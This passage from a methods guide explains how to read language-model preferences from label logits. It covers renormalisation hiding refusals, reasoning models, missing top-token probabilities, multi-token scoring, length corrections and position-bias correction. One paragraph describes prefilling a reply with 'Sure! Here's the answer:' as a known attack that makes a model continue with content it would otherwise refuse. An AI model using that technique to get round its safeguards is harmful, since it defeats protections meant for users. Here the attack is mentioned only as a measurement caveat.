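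This failure was easy to detect because the two questions had different labels. Guo and colleagues also studied a widely used software library whose prompt quotes a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. On MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B's most probable token was an answer letter all 500 times. On 129 of them it was C or D, which the true-or-false question doesn't offer, so many of the As and Bs were probably also answers to the quoted question. Even so, A and B would often have had plenty of probability between them. The same problem can occur in preference prompts that quote other material with lettered options, and the surest way to find it is to read some of the full replies.

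### What renormalising hides

Renormalised probabilities of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B look the same whether the two letters together hold nearly all of the probability or only 2% of it. At 2%, the model would begin its reply with A about once in 60 attempts and with B once in 250.

The other 98% of the probability might be on harmless preamble or on refusals. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token, "As", is not a valid answer. Renormalising over the answer tokens removes "As" along with "Sure" and "The", so a table of preferences built this way has an entry for every pair of tasks, even pairs where the model would have refused to choose.

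Prefilling can hide refusals too. AI safety researchers first studied it as an attack, because a reply that already begins "Sure! Here's the answer:" is more likely to continue with something the model would otherwise refuse to write. High label probabilities after "I choose Option" show that the model will name a letter once its reply has begun to state a choice. We also need to measure the probabilities without the prefilled words, or have the model write a reply, to find out whether it would have chosen at all.

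Researchers have not agreed on a minimum for the probability on the labels. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a sign of failure. Ansari required at least 0.10 for the main analyses, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excluded cases below 0.90 from any analysis that needed a complete distribution. None of these cut-offs guarantees a good reading. In the true-or-false prompts, the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about one in ten million. Yet when Guo and colleagues compared only those two words, the result separated the Qwen3 models' correct answers from their wrong ones well on a trivia test (0.86) and modestly on MMLU (0.66). The number forecasts had been useless at similarly tiny probabilities. A low total is therefore a reason to look more closely, and a researcher who still wants to use the scores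 has to show that they predict something.

When the answer labels hold little probability, some studies make the scores more even. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, describes a method that mixes the label probabilities with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform part more weight when the labels hold less probability. With 2% on the labels, the poem and the spreadsheet would each score about 0.5. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses a uniform distribution when it has no usable probability for any label. This avoids reporting a strong preference, such as 0.8, based on almost no probability. In a preference study, however, a score of 0.5 means that the model is indifferent, so these methods can make a refusal to choose look like indifference.

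It is safer for a preference study to report both the poem's share among replies that choose a task and the share of replies that choose nothing. If models mostly refuse when both tasks are unpleasant, the first figure alone describes an unrepresentative set of choices. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with human ones, makes a similar separation. It leaves invalid and refused replies out of its main accuracy figures and reports their rate separately. Because such replies may not occur at random, it also recalculates accuracy with each of them counted as a failure.

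### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so the first token of the reply is almost certain to be the marker that opens the reasoning. For Qwen3-0.6B, Ansari measured the marker's probability as 0.99965 and the combined probability of all the valid numbers as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

There are two ways to deal with this. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template, so the model began its reply as if it had finished thinking, and noted that the results may not apply to the model's default mode. *System1-Arena* lets GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, finish its reasoning and then reads the labels. The model's choice before reasoning can differ from its choice afterwards.

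Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two life stories it would prefer, both with and without reasoning. For direct choices, they turned reasoning off and started the reply with "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so the model only had to add a letter. When reasoning was on, they prefilled nothing and recorded the model's final answer.

Both versions were consistent when asked about the same pair again, with correlations of 0.83 for direct choices and 0.88 for reasoned ones. But the weight on a longer life, relative to income, was about 1.4 times that of the American respondents in the direct choices and about 2.3 times in the reasoned ones. For avoiding hardship at work, the figures were about 0.7 and 1.75. The direct choices were also biased against the story shown first, while the reasoned choices were biased towards it.

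Reasoning also changes what the size of a gap means. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. It had them reason and answer repeatedly on 200 mathematics problems, with their earlier reasoning and answers still in view. The first answer was somewhat uncertain, but after a single round its probability rose almost to 1. The paper argues that reasoning towards a conclusion has the same effect within an ordinary single reply, though less strongly. On another test, confidence in the predicted answer tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when the answer was wrong. These were questions of fact, so the effect on preferences may be a different size. Still, any model that has just written "I'd enjoy the poem more" is likely to give the poem's letter a very high score.

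Suppose a model's reasoning favours the poem in 70% of runs and the spreadsheet in 30%, and the letter it has argued for then gets a probability of 0.99. Each run shows a gap of about 4.6 nats, in one direction or the other. No single run shows how divided the model is. That information is in the average over runs:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is a chain of reasoning and *a* is an answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) works with this averaged distribution, which it estimates from several independently sampled chains. The probabilities have to be averaged before they are converted to a gap. In the example, the poem's average probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.696, which gives a gap of 0.83 nats. Averaging the gaps instead would give 1.84 nats, because the near-certainty after each chain would count as strength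 of preference.

### Models that return few scores or none

Access to the token probabilities of company-run models varies by model and changes quickly. For *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) could get probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, but none from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Wasson and colleagues (2026) could get some from Gemini and DeepSeek models, but still none from Claude. A study should therefore state how many token probabilities it received.

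If a label is missing from the returned list, its probability is unknown but can't be higher than that of the last token returned, which puts a lower limit on the gap. Suppose A has a probability of 0.95, B is missing, and the twentieth and last token has a probability of 0.0001. The gap is then at least ln(0.95 / 0.0001), or 9.2 nats. If only five tokens were returned and the fifth had a probability of 0.004, the lower limit would be only 5.5 nats.

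*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* instead fills in missing labels by dividing the leftover probability among them, up to a cap, and describes this as an approximation. That may be acceptable for a survey distribution in which the missing answers would have tiny probabilities anyway. It is much riskier for logit gaps, which depend on the ratio between two probabilities, so filling in 0.0001 rather than 0.000001 changes the gap by 4.6 nats.

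Short lists of top tokens are a particular problem when prompts have different numbers of options. If a model gives eight labels equal probability, the top five hold at most 62.5% of the total, so the prompt fails a 0.90 requirement even if every possible reply is a valid label. A two-option prompt with equally probable labels passes easily. Excluding the prompts that fail therefore removes mainly the longer ones where the model shows no clear preference.

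*Survey Response Generation* (2025) restricts the model's vocabulary to the tokens of the possible answers, so every option gets a probability. But because these probabilities are renormalised over the allowed tokens, they can't show how much probability the model gave to other tokens before the restriction.

### Estimating a gap from repeated answers

When no scores are available, the only method left is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The commonsense study collected 48 answers per statement, in six calls of eight. A model that reasons produces a new chain of reasoning before each answer, so the counts directly estimate the answer distribution averaged over those chains.

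Ansari compared calculated probabilities with sampled frequencies by drawing 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The calculated probability of a valid number was 0.150, and the share among the replies was 0.144. Among valid answers, the most probable number, 15, had a calculated probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Calculated scores can also vary between machines. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different hardware and numerical precision, the most probable number matched in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons.

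Counting adds sampling error, which is larger for gaps than the error in the probabilities might suggest. If *n* answers name one of the two options, and a share *p* of them name the poem, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which changes by 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) for each unit of change in *p*. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{SE(gap)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

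| Poem's true share | True gap | Standard error with 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 nats | 0.20 nats | 400 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 nats | 0.25 nats | 625 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 nats | 0.46 nats | about 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 nats | 1.0 nats | about 10,100 |

The formula is too optimistic in the last row. At a share of 0.99, there is a 37% chance that all 100 answers name the poem, which makes the estimated gap infinite. Statisticians often add half an answer to each count to avoid this, but the resulting estimate of 5.3 nats depends heavily on the amount added. It would be more accurate to report that none of the 100 answers named the spreadsheet.

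Only answers that name one of the two options count towards *n*. If three quarters of the replies are refusals, the researcher needs four times as many calls. Extra options have a similar effect. The formula is equivalent to $\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of answers for each option. With 80 answers for the poem and 20 for the spreadsheet, the standard error is 0.25 nats. If 100 answers are spread over five tasks, with 40 for the poem and 10 for the spreadsheet, the odds between those two are the same but the standard error rises to 0.35 nats.

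## Options that correspond to more than one token

In the examples so far, each option has one label and each label is one token. But a letter may be in the vocabulary several times, as "A", " A" with a leading space, and "a", and the model divides its probability among them. Some studies use no labels and score each option by its own words, so "sort a spreadsheet" has a score for each of its tokens. Either can change the size, and sometimes the sign, of the gap between two options' scores even when the model's preference is the same.

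### One label, several tokens

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. "A" at the start of a reply is therefore a different token from " A" after "I choose Option", and the two have separate logits. A researcher who reads the wrong one may find almost no probability on the labels even though the model would have answered with one of them.

The model can write only one token next, so the probability that it writes any one of several variants is the sum of their probabilities. If *S* is the set of variants that count as the answer A, then

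$$P(S) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} e^{z_s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A single token would have the same probability if its logit were

$$z_S = \ln \sum_{s \in S} e^{z_s}$$

When several tokens correspond to one option, their logits can be pooled with log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. If "A" has a logit of 21.0 and " A" has 20.0, the pooled logit is 21.3. A third variant at 15.0 would add less than 0.002. Averaging the logits would be a mistake, because the third variant would lower the average from 20.5 to 18.7 even though it makes the answer slightly more likely. Log-sum-exp also works on log-probabilities, because they differ from the logits by a constant that comes out of the sum.

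In *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) used this rule in a system that decides which of three statements about a picture is true. They pooled five spellings of "True", which differed in capitalization and leading space, did the same for "False", and took the difference between the two totals.

The lists of variants have to match across options. If an option has *m* variants with the same logit *z*, they pool to $\ln(m\,e^z) = z + \ln m$. Counting two equally likely variants for the poem's label and only one for the spreadsheet's therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap. That is nearly half of the original 1.5 nats and has nothing to do with either task. Counting five variants against one could add as much as 1.6 nats. Matching the lists mostly removes the problem. If "B" is at 19.5 and " B" at 18.5, they pool to 19.8, and the gap is 1.5 again.

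Matching lists can still treat the labels unequally, because "a" is an English word and "b" is not. Pooling "a" with "A" would count the reply "a poem, please" as choosing option A, even if the poem is option B. Cappelletti and colleagues described this misinterpretation, and pooling makes it worse. Variants also differ between languages. Pasa and colleagues chose their lists using English examples and reused them for Arabic, where accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower. They think reusing the lists, prompt wording and score weights explains much of the difference.

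Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so the label "1" is also the first token of "10", "11" and "12". In a numbered list of twelve options, the score of "1" therefore includes the probability of four answers.

### Scoring an option by its words

A study that scores the words of each option can format the prompt in several ways. In the cloze format, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares with lettered answers, the researcher appends each option to the question separately. The prompt leaves out the other options, so their order can't affect the score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also describes a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the researcher scores the full text of each one.

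In either format, the probability of a string comes from the chain rule. The probability of "I would rather not" is the probability of "I" after the question, times the probability of "would" after the question and "I", and so on to the last token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is an option of *L* tokens. Suppose we invite a model to do something, and "Yes" has a log-probability of −1.2. The four tokens of "I would rather not" have log-probabilities of −2.0, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, which add up to −2.8. The two options therefore have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.06, so "Yes" is about five times as likely, a difference of 1.6 nats.

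Each figure is the probability that the reply *begins* with the string, so the figure for "Yes" includes replies such as "Yes, but not today". If one option is the start of another, as with "tea" and "tea with milk", the longer one can never score higher, even if the model prefers it. Adding the end-of-reply token to both strings solves this, but it also gives a low score to an option that the model would normally go on to explain.

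The sum has to use log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its raw logit minus a constant, and that constant is different at every step:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j - \sum_{j=1}^{L} c_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of the option's token at step *j*, and $c_j$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits over the whole vocabulary at that step. Two single-token options have the same $c_1$ because both follow the same prompt. Each later token in a longer option follows the prompt plus the option's earlier tokens, so $c_j$ is different at each step. The score of a four-token option therefore includes four constants, and it shares only $c_1$ with the score of "Yes".

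If the four constants are 21.2, 19.0, 22.5 and 18.3, the raw logits of "I would rather not" are 19.2, 18.6, 22.2 and 18.2. They total 78.2, while the logit of "Yes" is 20.0, so the refusal is ahead by 58.2. Subtracting 25 from every logit in the vocabulary at every step changes no probability, but the totals become −21.8 and −5.0, which puts "Yes" ahead. Averaging the raw logits has the same problem. The refusal's average is 19.55, just below "Yes", but adding 4 to every logit at the second step alone would raise it to 20.55, above "Yes", without changing any probability.

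### Corrections for length

Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so longer options tend to have lower summed log-probabilities. Many researchers correct for this by dividing the sum by the option's length in tokens or, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) notes, in characters.

In the example, the mean log-probability per token is −1.2 for "Yes" and −0.7 for "I would rather not", so the correction reverses the order. Dividing by the number of tokens assumes that each token lowers the score by about the same amount for reasons unrelated to the answer. That assumption is false here, because nearly all of the drop in the refusal's score comes from its first token. The tokens after "I would" are highly probable, so they raise the mean. Even adding a full stop with a log-probability of −0.05 would raise the refusal's score from −0.70 to −0.57.

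Taking the mean also changes the scale of the gap between options. If both options have *L* tokens, dividing by *L* has the same effect on their shares as a temperature of *L*. Two ten-token options whose sums differ by 5 nats have shares of 99.3% and 0.7%, but their means differ by only 0.5 nats, which would give 62% and 38%. Similarly, if the strings "Option A" and "Option B" are scored instead of the letters, the shared word "Option" cancels from the difference between the sums, leaving the gap of 1.5 nats between the letters, but the mean halves that gap to 0.75.

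Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, saw this compression in an experiment on factual knowledge. They put each possible answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and compared sums with means over the whole sentence or the answer alone. The means gave better calibration (confidence closer to how often the model was right) but much lower accuracy. With the mean over the whole sentence, one model's confidence in its top answer never exceeded 0.5. They chose the plain sum across the whole sentence as the best compromise.

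Counting characters makes the score less dependent on the tokenizer, so a rare name split into five pieces no longer counts as five words. It still assumes that the penalty grows evenly with length. "Yes" has three characters and "I would rather not" has eighteen including spaces, which gives scores of −0.40 and −0.16, so the refusal scores higher here too. The widely used evaluation library lm-evaluation-harness divides by bytes instead. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, used this correction and found that it lowered accuracy for most models where answers differed slightly in length.

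### Different wordings of one answer

Length is only one reason a good option may score low. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that a model spreads its probability over every way of writing an answer, while a multiple-choice question lists only one. In their example, someone who wants to submerge himself in water must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. This leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", which may then score lower than "puddle", a more common word.

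This is the reverse of the pooling problem. If a model would call a task "write a poem", "write some poetry" or "compose a poem" with equal probability, and the researcher scores only the first, the task's log-probability comes out ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, lower than that of an equally likely task with only one natural name. Pooling the wordings would fix this in principle, but nobody can list them all. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are equally good explanations of why a bar closed, yet GPT-3 gave them log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. That gap of four nats is far larger than most preferences researchers would want to measure.

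Competition can't always change which option comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which it can't. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the difference between the top two, the top option would stay ahead even if all the outside probability belonged to the second. In the original poem example, the outside probability is 0.04 and the difference is 0.61, so competition can't change the order. The gap in log-probability would be 1.30 nats if the whole 0.04 went to the second option and 1.55 nats if it went to the first. With "Yes" and "I would rather not", the outside probability is 0.64 and the difference is only 0.24, so the order could easily change.

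Holtzman and colleagues' remedy was to divide the option's probability by its probability without the question. In logarithms, the score is

$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y \mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is a short neutral prompt. Other papers call this score pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much more likely the question makes the answer, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage just for being rare. For questions about causes, the neutral prompt was simply the word "because". Suppose that after a neutral prompt "Yes" has a log-probability of −1.0 and "I would rather not" has −9.0. The corrected scores are −0.2 and +6.2, a large lead for the refusal. With another neutral prompt, the two might have −1.5 and −2.5, and the corrected scores would be +0.3 and −0.3. The method therefore assumes that the researcher has found a prompt that measures how common a phrase is and nothing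 else.

That assumption is a problem in a preference study. A natural choice of neutral prompt is "The task I would most like to do is", but a model that prefers poems will give poems a high probability there too. Dividing by that probability would remove much of the preference the study is meant to measure.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on 16 sets of questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the size, dividing by the neutral probability was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. It was not always the best choice, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model show:

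| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The exceptions make sense because many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange sentences in themselves, so an ending's probability without the question is useful information, and dividing by it discards that information. That probability is also useful in ARC-Easy, where the right answer is often a stock phrase. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found the same pattern on ARC-Easy. An English model with about a billion parameters got 71.6% with the sum, 66.6% per character, 65.7% per token and 61.2% with PMI. A Spanish model of the same size got 4.4 to 8.0 points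 less, depending on the scoring method, but the two models did equally well when they had to write out their answers.

To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about cause and effect. They scored "the bar closed" after each of the explanations "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", instead of scoring the explanations after "the bar closed because". The scored string was then the same for both options, so its length and wording could not favour either one, and the sum, the mean and the corrected score all gave identical answers. They concluded that competition was the main reason the uncorrected scores did worse on the original questions. The evidence for this is mixed, because reversing the questions raised the accuracy of the plain sum for only four of the eight model sizes, and lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest.

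### Comparing words with labels

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of reading an answer from the same model. The questions tested whether a model understands what a speaker means, in seven categories that included irony, deceit and metaphor. Each category had 20 to 40 items, each with two, four or five options. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL.

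For string scoring, they scored each option's words separately, with and without corrections for length and for how likely the option was without the story. For label scoring, they listed all the options and read the probabilities of the labels. They also let the models write freely, asked them to rate each option on a five-point scale, and measured the similarity between a model's internal representations of the question and each option.

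Label scoring gave the best results for three of the four models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote freely, and even string scoring worked better for it than label scoring. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by question type. The ratings took more computation and had no clear advantage. Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the scores with people's answers, and the methods that found the right option more often generally matched those answers better. The study used one small set of English items and four models that are now old, so it is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that label scoring is always best.

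A larger comparison points the same way. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, tested four open models on 12,751 questions from Spanish medical and scientific exams. In one condition the models saw numbered options and wrote the number of their answer. In the other, the researchers took the option with the highest mean log-probability per token. On the English translations, the accuracies were:

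| Model | Writes the option's number | Mean per token of the option's words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.2% | 54.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 47.9% |

Correa-Guillén and colleagues attribute the difference partly to scoring each option independently, which prevents a model from comparing the options and eliminating bad ones. They may be right, but the conditions also differed in what was scored and in the correction for length. Results from the picture task suggest that judging options separately need not reduce accuracy so much. When Pasa and colleagues' model saw one statement at a time and answered "True" or "False", the statement with the highest gap was the right one in 94.4% of 500 items. When the model saw all three statements and answered with a number, it was right in 95.0%, or three more items. Both versions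 scored short, fixed answers rather than the words of the statements. Much of the loss on the exam questions may therefore come from scoring the words of the options.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) separates some of these causes with two comparisons. The first compares the likelihoods of the same option texts with and without labels in the prompt. The second uses identical labelled prompts and compares scoring the option text with scoring the label. The paper acknowledges that the second comparison changes the length and tokens of the scored answer as well as its form.

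### Reading a whole option from one step

Another method takes less computation because it avoids running the model once for each option. It looks up the logits of every option's tokens at the answer position, as if each token could come next. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring from Logits*, tested four versions, which scored each option by its first token's logit, its last token's logit, or the average or sum of all its tokens' logits.

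All of these logits come from the same step, so they share one constant. It cancels when we compare first tokens, last tokens or averages, but it cancels from sums only if the options have equal numbers of tokens. The sum for a four-token option includes the constant four times, while the sum for a one-token option includes it once. The average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same score if they used the same tokens. Using only the first token gives the same score to any two options that start with the same token, such as "I would rather not" and "I would love to".

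On ARC, a test of school science with about four options per question, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B got 91.7% of questions right when it wrote its answers. The four shortcuts scored between 35% and 39%. On MMLU, written answers scored 58.9% and the shortcuts scored 26% to 27%, where guessing would score 25%. The shortcuts did help the base version of Mistral 7B, which often failed to answer in the required format. Its written answers scored 29.3% on ARC, and averaging the logits raised this to 54.4%.

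Ma and colleagues read the logits of the options' words rather than their letters, so their results aren't evidence against reading labels. The results do show that the answer position may reveal little about a long option. On MMLU, accuracy fell as the options got longer. The shortcuts are mainly useful for very long lists, such as the 94,739 diagnosis codes in one clinical task, where they were about 22 to 58 times faster than generating an answer.

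### When to use single-token labels

For most preference studies, single-token labels are the better choice. The labels are equally long, their scores share one constant, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the actual odds. The researcher doesn't need to decide whether to correct the score of "write a poem" for being shorter or more common than "reconcile the quarterly accounts". The researcher still needs to check that every label is a single token in every model's tokenizer, and to pool the same variants for each label.

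The main drawback of labels is that they introduce label bias and position bias, so each option set needs several prompts with the options rearranged. Labels also require the model to connect a letter with the option it stands for. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* notes that this takes an understanding of the multiple-choice format, which a small base model may lack. For such a model, or when there are too many options to list, scoring the words of the options may be the only practical method.

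A researcher who has to score words can reduce the problems by writing options of similar length and style, such as "write a short poem" and "sort a long spreadsheet". Reporting the plain sum along with at least one corrected score also helps, since a preference that changes sign between them depends on the correction. The researcher can also keep the scored answer fixed, as with the reversed questions, by describing one task at a time, asking whether the model would like to do it, and taking the gap between "Yes" and "No". This removes differences in length and wording from the scored answer, but it measures willingness to do each task, not a choice between them. Comparing the two gaps also assumes that a one-nat gap reflects the same difference in willingness in both prompts.

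## Removing the effects of labels and list position

Suppose the poem is option A, the spreadsheet is option B, and the logit of A is 2.0 nats higher than the logit of B. We then swap the two tasks, and the logit of A is still higher, by 1.0 nat. The model favored A both times, so it favored the poem once and the spreadsheet once. But the difference was larger when A was the poem, which suggests a weak preference for the poem and a strong tendency to answer A.

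### Swapping two options

Let *d* be the model's preference for the poem over the spreadsheet, in nats, and let *b* be the advantage that A has over B whatever the letters stand for. If the two simply add, the A-minus-B gaps in the two orders are

$$g_1 = d + b, \qquad g_2 = -d + b$$

The swap reverses the sign of the preference and leaves the bias alone. Half the difference between the gaps therefore gives the preference, and half their sum gives the bias:

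$$d = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2} = \frac{2.0 - 1.0}{2} = 0.5, \qquad b = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2} = \frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

Buchanan and Foster applied this mirrored correction to their portfolio choices. In the example, the poem's share is 88% in the first order and 27% in the second, which gives a corrected share of 62%. Averaging the two shares would give 57%, a gap of only 0.30 nats, because the bias adds to the logits, not to the probabilities. Counting which task won in each order would give a tie, so recording only wins can miss any preference weaker than the bias.

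A comes first in both prompts, so *b* combines label bias with position bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate them in 20 models. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly over four letters, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. They also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. The four accuracies had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Telling the model to consider the options without bias didn't reduce this (6.1), and shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, hardly changed it (5.1). Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the imbalance, although removing them slightly increased it in the larger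 Llama 2 models on two of three tests.

The mirrored correction works for either kind of bias, as long as the bias adds to the logit and doesn't depend on the content. Suppose instead that A's advantage is 1.5 when A stands for the poem and 0.9 when it stands for the spreadsheet. With the same true preference of 0.5, the gaps are 2.0 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. The error is half the difference between the two biases. It can't be detected from the two gaps alone, because there are three unknowns, the preference and the two biases.

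Reading more pairs of tasks can show whether the bias depends on their content. If it doesn't, half the sum of the gaps should be about the same for every pair. If half the sum is 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 for another, the bias depends on the tasks, and the corrected gaps are suspect.

### A null test with identical options

The most direct way to measure the bias is to offer the same option twice. Buchanan and Foster paired each of their 170 portfolios with itself, so that no preference could favor either letter. They converted each gap *g* into an index,

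$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|g|}}$$

which is 1 when there is no bias and approaches 0 as the bias grows. The average index ranged from 0.836 down to 0.000 across twelve models. Solving for the gap gives ln(2/*R* − 1). Because large gaps barely move the index, this is a lower limit on their average size. Dividing by the scale factor $\kappa$, which Buchanan and Foster estimated from other prompts, expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return. The two bias columns below follow from their figures by arithmetic:

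| Model | Average index | Bias, at least | $\kappa$ (nats per point of return) | Bias in points of return, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.33 nats | 0.039 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.41 nats | 0.249 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.9 nats | 0.162 | 11 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.1 nats | 0.098 | 31 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | about 7.6 nats | 0.632 | about 12 |

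Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest bias in nats, but its preferences are also small in nats, so the bias still has as much effect as 8.5 points of return. Researchers therefore have to judge a bias against the size of the gaps they want to measure. The direction of the bias also varies, since all seven open models except Gemma 4 31B favored the first option.

In the null test, this bias has no economic consequence, as Buchanan and Foster argue, because both letters lead to the same portfolio. But it can also affect the logit gap between two different portfolios, which is why they mirrored their other prompts.

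A model may treat a choice between identical options, such as "A: write a poem. B: write a poem", as a mistake. Two different tasks that the model values equally would be more natural, but the researcher would have to know in advance that it values them equally. It is safer to run the identical pair alongside ordinary pairs in both orders. If the identical pair's gap (A's logit minus B's) matches the average gap across the two orders of the ordinary pairs, the bias is probably the same when the model has a real choice.

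### Rotating a longer list

With three or more options, one swap no longer gives every option every place. Cyclic rotation moves each option one place along the list, with the last going to the front, until each has held every place. Take three tasks whose content is worth 1.0 nats (the poem), 0.5 (the spreadsheet) and 0 (an essay), and suppose the bias adds 1.5 to A, nothing to B and 0.3 to C. The three prompts then give these scores:

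| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | poem 2.5 | spreadsheet 0.5 | essay 0.3 |
| Second | essay 1.5 | poem 1.0 | spreadsheet 0.8 |
| Third | spreadsheet 2.0 | essay 0.0 | poem 1.3 |
| Average for the letter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The A token has the highest logit every time, but averaging the logits by task gives 1.6 for the poem, 1.1 for the spreadsheet and 0.6 for the essay. Each average includes the mean of the three biases, which is 0.6, so the differences between tasks are correct.

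The general argument is the same. If option *i* in place *j* has a score of $c_i + b_j$, its average log-probability over the *K* rotations is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \ln q_t(i) = c_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \ln Z_t$$

Here $q_t(i)$ is the renormalised probability of option $i$ in prompt $t$, and $Z_t$ is the normalising total for that prompt. Only $c_i$ differs between options. With two options, this is the mirrored correction.

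Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, tested rotation on two 20-option tasks, sorting bank customers' messages by type of request and newsgroup posts by topic. They ran eleven open models on 300 items per task and counted how often the top option changed when the list was reversed. With single readings, it changed 33% of the time on both tasks. With rotation, it changed 14% of the time for the banking messages and 18% for the newsgroup posts. The rate fell for every model on both tasks. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.7% for the banking messages and from 60.9% to 66.8% for the newsgroup posts.

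On a two-option task, rotation reduced the rate from 0.18 to zero. Reversing two options produces the same pair of prompts, so the average can't change, whatever form the bias takes. The drop to zero is therefore not evidence that the bias simply adds to the logits.

Rotation takes *K* prompts per option set, each listing *K* options. Zhang and colleagues used fewer prompts by stopping once one option was far enough ahead. For Qwen2.5-7B on an 18-option task, this cut the average number of prompts to 10.6 and changed fewer than 1% of the choices. Stopping early is less suitable for measuring preferences, because the options haven't all appeared in the same positions and the gaps between their scores still contain some bias.

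### Estimating the bias once and dividing it out

A large study can avoid rotating every option set because one set of rotations measures the bias as well as the preferences. In the table above, the averages for the letters are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.8. Each is that letter's bias plus 0.5, the mean value of the tasks.

Zheng and colleagues introduced this way of estimating a label prior, which is the probability a model gives each label regardless of the option it stands for. Their method, PriDe, assumes that

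$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P(\text{option})$$

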